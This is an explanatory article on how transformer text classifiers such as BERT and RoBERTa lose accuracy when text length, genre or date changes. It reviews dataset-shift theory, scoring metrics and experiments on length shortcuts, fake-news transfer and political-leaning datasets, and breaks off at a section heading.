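# How transformer text classifiers fail when text length, genre or date changes

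## Transformer text classifiers and the three ways their input can change

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "fake" or "real" for a news story, or "left-leaning" or "right-leaning" for a speech. Since about 2018, researchers have mostly built these programs from a transformer, a type of neural network that processes all the words of a passage together and weighs each one against the others. They take a transformer already trained on a huge body of ordinary text, add a small output layer, and train the result on labelled examples of the task. These classifiers often label more than 90% of fresh examples from the same collection correctly. But accuracy may be a good deal lower when people use a classifier trained on full newspaper articles to sort headlines, tweets, parliamentary speeches, or news from ten years later.

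Most of these transformers are encoders, such as Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa. An encoder turns a whole text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not write text of its own. Encoders are still used in 2026, when anyone can ask a chatbot to label an article, mainly because they cost less. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, sorted short news items by topic at January 2026 prices. A million items cost about $6 to $10 with encoders and $276 to $1,272 with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The encoders were also more accurate on that task, though the generative models led by a point or two on film reviews. Both generative models are well behind the current ones, and the encoders had 120,000 labelled examples from the same collection as the test, which is the most favourable setting for them. Still, the cost gap matters to anyone with a hundred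 million posts to label. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, point out that developers even use encoders to filter the training text of large generative models.

### From article to label

*Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (Park, Vyas and Shah, 2022) reports an average length of 744 tokens for a set of news articles labeled as hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) or not.

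The classifier first splits the article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, fixed a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens before they trained the network. Common words have their own tokens. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, such as "flightless" into "flight" and "less", and does the same with words coined after 2018.

The next step is truncation. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and two of those are special markers, which leaves 510 for the article (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019, *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*). The simplest practice is to keep the first 510 and discard the rest. This removes nearly a third of the example article, and the output doesn't show that anything is missing. More than half of the hyperpartisan set (53.5%) exceeds the limit. For a straight news report the loss may do little harm, because reporters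 tend to put the main facts first. *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) found that keeping the opening of Indonesian news articles worked better than any other way of shortening them. But when a columnist saves the main point for the last paragraph, truncation can remove it.

Each remaining token becomes a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The encoder adds a second vector for the token's position, since otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. BERT learned its position vectors during training and has exactly 512 of them, so it has no vector for position 513. The vectors for later positions were also trained much less. Attention, the step that compares tokens with each other, requires computation that grows with the square of the length, so a text four times as long needs sixteen times as much. To save time, Devlin and colleagues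 ran 90% of the training steps on sequences of 128 tokens and used 512 only for the last 10%. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained on full-length sequences throughout.

The vectors then pass through twelve attention layers. In each layer, every token's vector takes in a weighted mix of information from all the others, with weights that depend on what the tokens are. "Bank" beside "interest rate" therefore gets a different vector from "bank" beside "river". After the last layer, the vector of the marker at the start of the text, which we call h, serves as a summary of the whole text.

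The output layer holds one list of weights, w, for each label. It multiplies each list with h to get a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c | h) = exp(w_c · h) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h)

If "fake" scores 2.0 and "real" scores 0.5, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. The probabilities of the available labels always add up to one. The classifier has no label for "neither" or "too little text to tell", so it will label even a soup recipe fake or real. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with news topics, where a classifier assigns text on a new topic to one of the topics in its training data.

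### Two dates in every classifier

Training has two stages. In the first, called pre-training, developers hide some of the tokens in a large body of unlabelled text (15% in BERT's case) and train the network to predict them from the context. BERT's text consisted of 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. To predict hidden tokens well, the network has to learn grammar and which names go with which words. In text from the years when Angela Merkel governed Germany, "Merkel" is a good guess for a hidden word near "chancellor", and that association stays in the network after the chancellor has changed.

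The second stage, fine-tuning, uses labelled examples to adjust all the weights so that the correct label gets a higher probability. For a task with two labels, the output layer adds only 1,536 weights to the roughly 110 million that come from pre-training.

Every classifier has two dates: the pre-training cut-off, which is the date of the latest pre-training text, and the date of the labelled examples. Either can be out of date without the other. Liu and colleagues pre-trained RoBERTa on text that includes 63 million English news articles, crawled between September 2016 and February 2019. If someone fine-tunes RoBERTa on this year's labelled examples, the classifier still relies on associations from 2019 or earlier. A brand-new encoder fine-tuned on articles from the 2016 US election has recent associations but old labelled examples.

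An outdated encoder is harder to fix than outdated labels. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on a single Google processor to fine-tune BERT for any result in their paper. Pre-training RoBERTa took the equivalent of 1,024 days on one graphics processor, according to *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025). People therefore update the labels and keep the old encoder. Le Breton and colleagues counted more than 110 million combined downloads of BERT and RoBERTa years after their release, and say the knowledge in such encoders is increasingly outdated.

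NeoBERT is their replacement. ModernBERT, from Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, is another.

| Encoder | Longest input, in tokens | Pre-training text | Date of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 512 | books, Wikipedia | 2018 at the latest |
| RoBERTa | 512 | the same, plus news and web pages | news up to February 2019 |
| ModernBERT | 8,192 | web pages, code, scientific papers | undisclosed |
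| NeoBERT | 4,096 | RefinedWeb, a large web crawl | 2023 |

BERT came out in October 2018, so its data cannot date from 2019, as Le Breton and colleagues state. UltraBERT, the newest model in the family, accepts inputs of up to about 32,000 tokens.

NeoBERT and ModernBERT replace the fixed list of position vectors with a method that builds the distance between tokens into the attention step, which allows longer inputs. But training again included few long texts, and only near the end. NeoBERT was trained for a million steps on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens and only 50,000 steps on longer ones. A longer limit also doesn't help a classifier whose labelled examples were all short. Training text also ages, and text from 2023 is three years old by the end of 2026.

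### Length, genre and date

Length is the easiest of the three changes to measure, and it varies a lot even among news collections. Sun and colleagues report that items in AG's News, a popular English benchmark, average 44 tokens, and none reaches the limit. Articles in the Chinese collection Sogou News average 737 tokens, and 46% exceed the limit. When a classifier trained on long texts is given short ones, nothing is truncated, but most of the evidence is missing. When a classifier trained on short texts is given long ones, some are truncated, and the input contains positions and sentence patterns that were absent from the labelled examples.

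Genre is the kind of text, as distinct from its topic. *Automatic Detection of Text Genre*, an early paper on the subject, defines it as a widely recognized class of texts with a common communicative purpose and some shared formal features. The paper was written with library users in mind, who specify both genre and topic when they ask for novels about the French Revolution or editorials about the supercollider. A report that the central bank has raised interest rates and a column condemning the decision have the same topic but different genres.

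In practice the distinction is less clear. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) separates hard news, opinion, entertainment gossip and promotional texts, but it defines hard news partly by topic (politics, economics, science, crime) and partly by style. *ChatGPT* (2023), a paper on automatic genre identification, uses a single news class for both objective and subjective texts that report a recent event. A result about "news" under one scheme may not hold under the other.

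The third change is in the date of the text. Over time, new people, events and words appear, old ones drop out, and some of the remaining words take on new meanings.

### Three kinds of shift

Users can see changes in length, genre and date. Statisticians classify these changes by how they affect the probabilities of texts and labels. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of a text x and its correct label y, which is how often each combination of text and label occurs. This distribution is the product of p(x), how common each text is, and p(y|x), how likely each label is to be correct for a given text.

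In covariate shift the texts change and the rule that connects them to labels stays put. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), p(x)p(y|x) becomes q(x)p(y|x). Suppose a topic classifier from 2018 meets the news of spring 2020. A story about crowded hospitals still belongs under "health", just as it would have before, but the stories are full of words and situations that the training data lacked. (If the editors introduce a separate label for the pandemic, the problem is worse, because the classifier has no such output.)

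The second kind is a shift in the class prior p(y), the share of texts that belong to each class. Suppose a developer trains a fake-news detector on equal numbers of fake and real articles. *The news we use*, a review of psychological research on fake news, cites an estimate that fake news may make up less than 1% of the news people consume. If fake and real articles each still look the way they did in training, the developer can use Bayes' theorem to correct the detector's probabilities by multiplying each label's probability by its new share, dividing by its old share, and rescaling the results to add up to one. An article with a 0.90 probability of being fake under the training shares has odds of 9 to 1. At a true share of 1%, those odds shrink to 9 to 99, and the probability drops to about 0.08. The correction requires at least a decent estimate of the new share.

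Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the correct label for the same text changes. For example, "Britain is a member of the European Union" was true until the end of January 2020 and has been false since. Handling the old data more carefully does not solve this problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes such changes as external to the learning procedure and states that no method can be robust against arbitrary ones.

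A change in one of the three can change the others. When the class prior moves from 50% to 1%, the mix of texts changes too, and so does the probability that a given suspicious article is fake, which is why the correction above was necessary. In practice, the three also rarely occur alone, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens*. Suppose a detector is trained on a balanced set of articles from 2016 and then used on social media posts from 2026. The posts are shorter and more conversational and mention different people, a different proportion of them are fake, and some claims that were true in 2016 are false by 2026, or the reverse. Even cutting an article down to its headline changes more than p(x), because the headline may leave out the sentence that made the article fake. If the detector's accuracy falls by fifteen points, nobody can tell from that figure alone which of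 these changes was responsible. Part of the fall may also come from shortcuts, which are features, such as a publisher's name, that predicted the label in the old data but have no real connection to the task.

### How to score a classifier

How much performance falls also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a detector checks 100 articles, 20 of them fake, and flags each one it gives a probability above 0.5 of being fake.

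| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 15 | 5 |
| Real articles | 10 | 70 |

Accuracy is 85%, only five points more than a detector would score by passing every article as real. Precision is the share of flagged articles that really are fake, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of fake articles that the detector flags, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), which comes to 0.67. The same calculation for the class "real" gives an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, 0.78 here, so it counts the small class as much as the large one. A detector that passes everything as real gets a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

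If the share of fakes drops to 1% and the detector's error rates stay the same, then among 10,000 articles it catches 75 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags about 1,240 real ones. Recall is still 0.75, but precision falls from 0.60 to 0.06, even though the detector is no worse at telling a fake article from a real one.

All these figures depend on the threshold of 0.5. Two other common measures need no threshold and depend only on how the detector ranks the articles. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each fake article, where each value counts only that article and those ranked above it. Suppose the detector ranks five articles in the order fake,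 real, real, fake, real. Precision is 1 at the first fake article and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. The fake article ranks higher in four of the six pairs of a fake and a real article, so ROC-AUC is 0.67.

Replacing each real article in that list with ten just like it leaves ROC-AUC at 0.67 but lowers average precision to 0.55. Average precision can therefore be lower on later news simply because the positive class has become rarer.

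## Experiments that change text length

A classifier can fail on texts longer or shorter than those it was trained on for three reasons. Truncation may cut off the passage that determines the label. A short text may not contain enough evidence, as with the headline "Minister resigns after report", which could belong to a true story or an invented one. Or the classifier may have learned to treat length itself as evidence, for example if the fake articles in its training data happened to be longer than the real ones.

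Each of these failures needs a different test. If truncation causes the errors, keeping a different part of the text or using an encoder with a longer input limit should restore accuracy. If short texts contain too little evidence, even a classifier trained on short texts will do badly on them. If the classifier relies on length, adding a few neutral sentences can change the predicted label. Few of the experiments below include more than one of these tests, so it is often hard to tell which failure they measured.

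### Training on one length and testing on another

The Korean website Naver Movies has one channel for short reviews, which come with ratings, and another for long reviews, which often don't. It would therefore be useful to train a classifier on the short reviews and use it to label the long ones. In *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification*, Amplayo, Lim and Hwang (2019) trained a multilingual version of BERT on each length and tested it on the other. They measured the transfer loss, which is the error rate of a classifier trained on the other length minus that of one trained on the same length as the test reviews. Because both classifiers are tested on the same reviews, a lack of evidence in short reviews should hurt both, and most of the difference comes from the mismatch in length.

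| Reviews | Average words, short and long | Loss when trained on long, tested on short | Loss when trained on short, tested on long |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, films | 22 and 372 | 5.3 points | 5.7 points |
| English, restaurants | 22 and 249 | 4.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Korean, films | 12 and 57 | 3.0 points | 10.0 points |

BERT lost accuracy in all six cases, and lost more going from short to long texts. Amplayo and colleagues suggest that a word's strength depends on the length of the text. "Good" may be the whole verdict in a ten-word review, but may refer only to the soundtrack in a 300-word review.

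The experiments were small, with 1,600 training reviews and 400 test reviews for each length, so a loss of three points amounts to twelve reviews. The short and long English film reviews also differ in more than length. The short ones are sentences that earlier researchers picked by hand from Rotten Tomatoes, and the long ones are whole reviews from IMDb. The restaurant and Korean pairs are better evidence because each comes from a single site (Yelp and Naver, respectively), and they also show the largest losses.

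Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a loss of similar size for sarcasm. XLM-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa pre-trained on 100 languages, was fine-tuned on forum posts that averaged 49 words and reached a macro-F1 of 0.642 on tweets that averaged 14 words. The same encoder fine-tuned on tweets reached 0.688, so the loss was only 4.6 points, even though the platform and the style of sarcasm changed along with the length. There is no usable result for training on tweets and testing on forum posts, because Haroon describes that test in one place as a collapse that recurred over several runs and in another as prevented by a technical error.

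A mismatch in length usually lowers these classifiers' scores by about three to ten points. Much larger failures occur when a classifier uses length as a cue for the label.

### Making length predict the label

In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) isolated the effect of classifiers learning to use text length as a cue. They had first seen it in insurance, where they wanted to warn analysts early about very costly claims. The files on those claims differ in length from ordinary files, and their models learned to use that difference. To study the problem on public data, they created the same imbalance in four datasets.

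Researchers found that 127 tokens was the length that best separated positive from negative Yelp reviews by length alone. They kept only the negative reviews above that length and the positive reviews below it, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Each remaining review still had its original words and correct label. The researchers did the same with Amazon reviews at 92 tokens. The other two datasets consist of sentence pairs labeled by how the two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. For these, the researchers gave each label its own range of lengths.

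They then divided the ordinary test reviews into two sets. One contains long negative reviews and short positive ones, as in the altered training data. The other contains short negative reviews and long positive ones. A classifier that relies on the words should do about equally well on both, and RoBERTa did when they fine-tuned it on the unaltered Yelp data (98.0% and 97.1%).

After fine-tuning on the altered data, RoBERTa labelled 100% of the reviews correctly when the link between length and label held and 0% when it was reversed. Accuracy was also 100% and 0% on the Amazon reviews and on the sentence pairs with two labels. On the sentence pairs with three labels, accuracy was 100% when the link held and 13.3% when it was reversed, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

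Accuracy on the full Yelp test set was 56%. The classifier was right about every review that fit the length rule and wrong about every review that didn't, so 56% is also the share of ordinary Yelp reviews that fit the rule. Length is therefore almost useless for predicting sentiment in ordinary reviews, but RoBERTa relied on it completely when it was a reliable predictor in the training data.

Classes in real collections usually overlap in length, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the experiment with partial overlap. At 50% overlap, for instance, they kept positive Yelp reviews of up to 230 tokens and negative ones of at least 90, which meant that reviews of 90 to 230 tokens could be positive or negative.

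| Overlap of the two classes in length (Yelp) | All test reviews | Link kept | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (unaltered data) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

The Amazon reviews were more sensitive. Accuracy on the reversed set had already fallen to 77% at 80% overlap, and it was 38% at 50% overlap.

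At 50% overlap, many training reviews could not be labelled from their length alone, yet the classifier still got more than half of the reversed Yelp reviews wrong. A developer who tested it on texts set aside from the same collection would have no reason to suspect this, because those texts have the same link between length and label as the training texts. The classifier would score 99% on them, one percentage point higher than the classifier trained on unaltered data.

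A larger or different encoder didn't help. Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the Yelp experiment at 0% overlap with the large version of RoBERTa, with ELECTRA, which was pre-trained on a different task, and with BigBird, which accepts longer texts. All three labelled every review correctly when the link between length and label held, and almost none when it was reversed.

Every result in the paper comes from a single run. This hardly matters for a gap between 100% and 0%, but differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. None of the four datasets is a news collection, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne think that most public datasets do not have the problem.

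### How length gets into the vector

RoBERTa's output layer uses only h, the vector that summarises the text, so any information about length must reach it through h. To find out where the shortcut forms, Baillargeon and Lamontagne divided RoBERTa into three parts and trained each in isolation on the altered data.

| Part trained | All test reviews | Link kept | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and position vectors | 55% | 54% | 55% |
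| The twelve attention layers | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Output layer | 77% | 98% | 51% |

The attention layers alone reproduced the full effect. The result for the output layer is more surprising, because the encoder kept its pre-trained weights in that run. So h must already carry a good deal of information about length, and some about sentiment, from pre-training.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne were surprised that training the token and position vectors had so little effect, since position vectors look like the natural place to store length. But accuracy in that run was close to 50% on all three test sets, so the classifier had learned hardly anything about length or sentiment. The pre-trained position vectors were also present in the other two runs, and the attention layers may well have read the length from them.

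Attention may also contribute to failures on longer texts. It turns scores into weights with the same softmax formula as the output layer, so the weights sum to one and a longer text splits that total among more tokens. Suppose one token matters for the label and has a score of 5, while all the others have a score of 0. Among 50 other tokens, its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 50), or 0.75. Among 500 others, its weight drops to 0.23, and most of the attention output comes from tokens that don't matter for the label.

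*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that the vectors of longer texts crowd into a narrow region, which makes them harder to tell apart and means they no longer match the vectors of short texts. The proposed explanation is that attention works like a low-pass filter, smoothing out the differences between tokens, and that this smoothing is stronger in longer texts. With BGE, a popular encoder for turning texts into vectors, accuracy on IMDb film reviews fell from 75.6% for short reviews to 59.0% for long ones.

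The proposed remedy, TempScale, adjusts the scores before they become weights, but brought only small gains. In the example above, multiplying all the scores by 1.46 would bring the weight of the important token back to 0.75. The right factor for real texts is less obvious, and earlier work proposed factors that grow with the text length n at rates ranging from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, proved that the right growth rate depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest one. Because that number differs between models, no single correction suits them all.

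Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, accept that the vectors of long texts crowd together but dispute that length is the main cause. They point instead to the mixing of different content into one vector. Suppose a text has k sentences, each with its own vector of length 1, and the vector of the text is their average. Let C_pair be the average cosine distance between two of the sentences (0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles). The average distance between the text and its own sentences is then

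C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair)

In this formula, the distance depends far more on how varied the sentences are than on how many there are. It is 0.05 for ten very similar sentences (C_pair = 0.1) and 0.26 for ten varied ones (C_pair = 0.5). Increasing the number of varied sentences from ten to forty raises it only to 0.28.

Real encoders do something more complicated than averaging, so Gao and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They lengthened sentences by repeating them, by adding the sentences that followed them in the original text, or by adding random sentences from the same collection. With scientific abstracts and BGE, adding ten random sentences drew the vectors together about three times as much as ten repetitions did. In search, a query still found the same nearest neighbour nearly every time after repetition, but only about 70% of the time after either kind of sentence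 was added, and less often as the texts grew.

This fits the "good" example from the film reviews, since a long review usually covers several subjects. But Gao and colleagues tested encoders without fine-tuning them for a particular label, and fine-tuning can train the attention layers to keep the information that the label depends on. The crowding of vectors is therefore a plausible reason why length matters, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a fine-tuned classifier will lose.

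### News collections with unequal lengths

Haroon looked for the length shortcut in two collections of Urdu news, each about half fake. In Ax-to-Grind, which has 10,083 items, the fake items average 117 words and the real ones 35. In Notri-Fact, which has 13,388 articles, both classes average between 160 and 170 words.

XLM-RoBERTa did well when it was trained and tested on the same collection, with a macro-F1 of 0.929 on Ax-to-Grind and 0.954 on Notri-Fact. But when Haroon fine-tuned it on Ax-to-Grind and tested it on Notri-Fact, it labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) fake. When it was fine-tuned on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind, its macro-F1 was 0.771, about 16 points below that of the classifier trained on Ax-to-Grind.

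Haroon gives the macro-F1 of the failed transfer as 0.005, which can't be right. A classifier would have to be wrong about nearly every article to score that low, and this one had a reported accuracy of 0.501. Even a classifier that labels everything fake gets a macro-F1 of about 0.33 on a balanced collection. The reported accuracy implies that about 17 of the 38 articles labelled "real" were real, which gives an F1 of 0.005 for the real class and 0.667 for the fake class, and a macro-F1 of about 0.34. The published figure is evidently the F1 of the real class alone.

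The classifier was useless on Notri-Fact with or without the correction. But the correction does weaken one of Haroon's arguments, that a score this far below chance proves the classifier was using a single rule unrelated to meaning. The counts of predicted labels are better evidence, but they show only that the classifier labeled nearly everything in Notri-Fact as fake, not why it did so.

Text length could plausibly explain the weaker transfer from Ax-to-Grind to Notri-Fact. Ax-to-Grind items average 76 words and 96 tokens, so at the same number of tokens per word, a typical Notri-Fact article has about 210 tokens. That is longer than 90% of Ax-to-Grind items, and most Ax-to-Grind items of that length are probably fake. The better transfer from Notri-Fact to Ax-to-Grind is consistent with this explanation, because real and fake articles in Notri-Fact differ little in length.

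Any of several other differences could also have made the classifier more likely to predict "fake". The real items in Ax-to-Grind come from the websites of newspapers and news channels, and the fake ones from fact-checking portals and social media captions. The most frequent words in Ax-to-Grind are about politics, while cricket and film are prominent in Notri-Fact. Each Notri-Fact text also combines an article's headline and body.

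The averages may also exaggerate the difference in length. The median item in Ax-to-Grind has 39 tokens, far below the mean of 96, so a minority of very long items pulls the mean up. Many of the fake items may be as short as the real ones. In the Yelp experiments, the damage depended on how much the two classes overlapped in length, but Haroon doesn't report the overlap.

Haroon tried to remove the length difference by cutting every Ax-to-Grind item to at most 50 words before training and testing. Macro-F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, which shows that the first 50 words contain nearly everything the classifier needs to do well on Ax-to-Grind. The experiment doesn't show that length caused the failure on Notri-Fact, because Haroon never tested the capped classifier on Notri-Fact. The cap also leaves part of the length cue in place, because real items average 35 words and a text of exactly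 50 words is still more likely to be fake.

A more informative test, and an easy one, would have been to cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words and run the original classifier on them. If it no longer labelled nearly all of them fake, length would be the likely cause, although cutting the articles also removes content. If it still did, the explanation would have to be source, topic or format.

Haroon's English results are even harder to attribute to length. They come from two collections: WELFake, where fake articles average 893 words and real ones 679, and ISOT, where the averages are 429 and 395. Classifiers trained on either collection failed on the other, with accuracies of 0.500 and 0.501. But Haroon cut every text to 256 tokens, and WELFake articles average 1,127 tokens. Most articles of both classes therefore filled the whole input, and little of the difference in length remained.

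For the classifier trained on ISOT, the publisher is a better explanation than text length. All the real articles in ISOT come from Reuters, and *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that the text "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier that relies on that word has little evidence to use in other datasets. The failure from WELFake to ISOT is harder to explain. The description of *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* lists Reuters as one of the four collections it merges, so the classifier had probably seen Reuters stories during training. One would want to rule out a data-handling error before attributing that result to length or publisher.

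In a larger study, *Input-Length Effects on Transformer-based Misinformation Detection*, Shehnaj and Razzaq (2026) merged four English collections into a balanced set of 157,690 items and reported results separately for short, medium and long texts. Macro-F1 rose steeply with length for both BERT and RoBERTa, but this may not mean that length itself makes texts easier to classify. The lower half of the table shows the share of each length group that comes from each collection, calculated from the paper's counts before balancing.

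| | Up to 145 tokens | 146 to 387 tokens | Over 387 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, RoBERTa | 0.840 | 0.958 | 0.983 |
| Macro-F1, BERT | 0.838 | 0.948 | 0.975 |
| From US Elections 2024 | 47% | 18% | 2% |
| From LIAR | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| From WELFake | 20% | 37% | 67% |
| From FNC-1 | 11% | 45% | 31% |

The groups differ in source as well as length. Over two thirds of the short texts come from US Elections 2024 and LIAR, and 98% of the long ones come from WELFake and FNC-1. LIAR consists of single claims with a median length of 17 tokens, and judging a claim is a different task from judging an article. The rise from 0.84 to 0.98 could be due to length, easier collections, or both.

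Shortcuts could also contribute. Shehnaj and Razzaq left web addresses in the texts, and their list of the words most typical of each class includes site names and a journalist's byline. Longer texts have more room for such clues. Scoring each length group separately within one collection would better distinguish the explanations. WELFake could be used for this, since it has more than 11,000 texts in every group.

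The paper also contradicts itself about how the models were trained. It states that each model was fine-tuned once on texts of all lengths, and later that each was fine-tuned separately on each length group, for 20 models in total. If the second account is correct, each classifier was tested only on the length group it was trained on, so the experiment didn't test a change of length.

The study is more informative about truncation. For texts above the limit, BERT and RoBERTa received only the first 256 and last 256 tokens, without the middle. Longformer, an encoder for long texts, received up to 4,096 tokens. On the long texts, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.983 and Longformer 0.979, so reading the middle brought no gain, and it took 0.49 seconds per text instead of 0.27. Shehnaj and Razzaq still recommend Longformer for long texts when it is important to miss as few cases as possible, because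 it had the highest recall on them. However, its macro-F1 on short texts was only 0.411, so it would be a poor choice for a mix of short and long texts.

That comparison holds for collections in which the opening or the ending of a text is enough to identify its class. Truncation may do more harm where the evidence is spread throughout the text, although 256 tokens were also enough to classify political leaning in an experiment described in the next section.

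### Remedies

The simplest remedy for a length shortcut is to remove the training texts that create it. Baillargeon and Lamontagne removed every training review whose length fell outside the range that both classes shared, and tested on ordinary reviews of all lengths. For Yelp, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 97.8% at 50% overlap and from 64.5% to 97.5% at 25% overlap. A classifier trained on the unaltered data reached 97.6%. Amazon reviews showed a similar gain at 25% overlap, from 60.0% to 94.7%.

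In the 25% case, the remaining Yelp reviews were all between about 100 and 150 tokens long, yet a classifier trained only on them still handled reviews of every length reasonably well. This is the clearest evidence that unfamiliar lengths need not do much harm when length doesn't predict the label. The losses of up to ten points in the 2019 experiments may partly reflect their smaller training sets and the larger difference in length between training and test texts. Those classifiers had only 1,600 training reviews, while the Yelp reviews came from a pool of half a million.

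Removing texts to balance length is impossible when the two classes share no lengths, and a small collection may not have many texts to spare. Removal also balances only length. If the long fake articles in a news collection come from one website and the short real ones from another, a classifier trained on the remaining texts can still learn to recognise the websites.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also tried changing the texts instead of discarding them. They used RoBERTa, which can fill in hidden words, to lengthen short reviews by inserting words and to shorten long reviews by replacing pairs of neighbouring words with a single word. This increased the overlap, but the results were mixed.

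| Overlap before the change | Yelp, before and after | Amazon, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.4% → 86.6% | 87.7% → 90.4% |
| 50% | 74.6% → 73.9% | 70.3% → 77.2% |
| 25% | 64.5% → 79.1% | 60.0% → 69.2% |
| 0% | 56.0% → 69.0% | 53.2% → 62.8% |

Baillargeon and Lamontagne conclude that the method helps on both datasets when overlap is 50% or less, but in their results the Yelp score falls slightly at 50%. At 80%, using the altered reviews lowers the score by almost eight points. Removal worked better in every case where it was possible. Rewriting is mainly worth considering when the classes hardly overlap, and even then the classifier remains far below its normal accuracy.

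For a length mismatch without a shortcut, Amplayo and colleagues made artificial training texts of the missing length by joining short reviews or splitting long ones. They then trained a network with separate components for whole texts and for segments. Its transfer loss ranged from −1.5 to 4.5 points, against 3.0 to 10.0 for BERT, where a negative loss means doing better than a classifier trained on the right length. The network was convolutional, an older design than the transformer, and they didn't try the same training method with BERT. Joining and splitting texts is riskier with news than with reviews, because half of a fake article may contain nothing false, while half of a positive review is usually still positive.

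Haroon recommends that anyone who publishes a collection report the length of the texts in each class and sample texts so that the lengths match. The skewed lengths in Ax-to-Grind show that averages alone would not be enough. The overlap in length between the classes is more useful, and a developer can calculate it from the training data in a few minutes, before fine-tuning. Building a reversed test set takes little more work, since it requires only long texts from the class that is usually short and short texts from the class that is usually long.

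## Tests on a different genre or source

A classifier trained on newspaper articles often has to label tweets, speeches, or articles from a newspaper outside its training data. Researchers test how well this works in three main ways.

In a leave-one-in test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on all the others. Most published classifiers are trained on a single dataset, so this test shows how they perform when users download them and apply them to other texts. An extreme case is a fake-news classifier trained on ISOT's news stories and tested on LIAR's one-sentence claims. In a leave-one-out test, researchers train on every dataset except one and test on the one left out. This shows whether more varied training data helps a classifier with unfamiliar texts.

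Both tests compare whole datasets, which tend to differ in several ways at once. An attribute holdout avoids some of these differences by starting from one large collection and keeping all texts with a certain attribute, such as a topic or a publisher, out of the training set. If the training and test texts are otherwise alike, the drop in accuracy comes from that attribute.

### Twelve datasets of political leaning

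Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, ran leave-one-in and leave-one-out tests on 12 English datasets of US political texts labelled left, centre or right. Seven contain news, two contain statements written by GPT-4, and the other three contain tweets, passages from party platforms and descriptions of podcast episodes, respectively. Texts average 11 words in one of the GPT-4 sets, 18 in the tweet set and 1,084 in the news set with the longest articles.

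The datasets also get their labels in different ways. In all seven news datasets the labels come from AllSides, a website that rates the leaning of US media, and in five of the seven each article gets its outlet's rating. A tweet counts as left if a Democrat wrote it, whatever it is about. A podcast description gets the show's leaning.

Volf and Simko cut every text to its first 256 tokens. This halved the training time and made no measurable difference to the scores, probably because the leaning of most political texts is clear early. They then fine-tuned several encoders on up to 2,000 texts from one dataset at a time. The table gives average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, separately for training datasets with and without a centre class. POLITICS is a version of RoBERTa with extra training on political news.

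| Encoder | Three classes: own dataset | Three classes: other datasets | Two classes: own dataset | Two classes: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.3 | 37.9 | 86.1 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 36.1 | 87.2 | 51.9 |
| DeBERTa V3 | 73.5 | 38.9 | 80.9 | 49.4 |
| POLITICS | 81.1 | 46.4 | 88.0 | 62.8 |

Random guessing scores about 33 with three classes and 50 with two, so the three general-purpose encoders did hardly better than guessing on unfamiliar datasets.

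In the most striking case, RoBERTa scored 99.6 on podcast descriptions after training on other descriptions from the same dataset, and 44.5 on the remaining datasets. Nobody can judge political leaning that reliably from a 100-word description. Episodes of the same show probably ended up in both the training and test sets, and their descriptions are likely to repeat the names of the show and its hosts, so a classifier can get a nearly perfect score by recognising the show.

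The scores on other datasets may even be slightly too high. Three of the news datasets share thousands of articles with one another, and the averages appear to include scores from those pairs.

### Nine published classifiers

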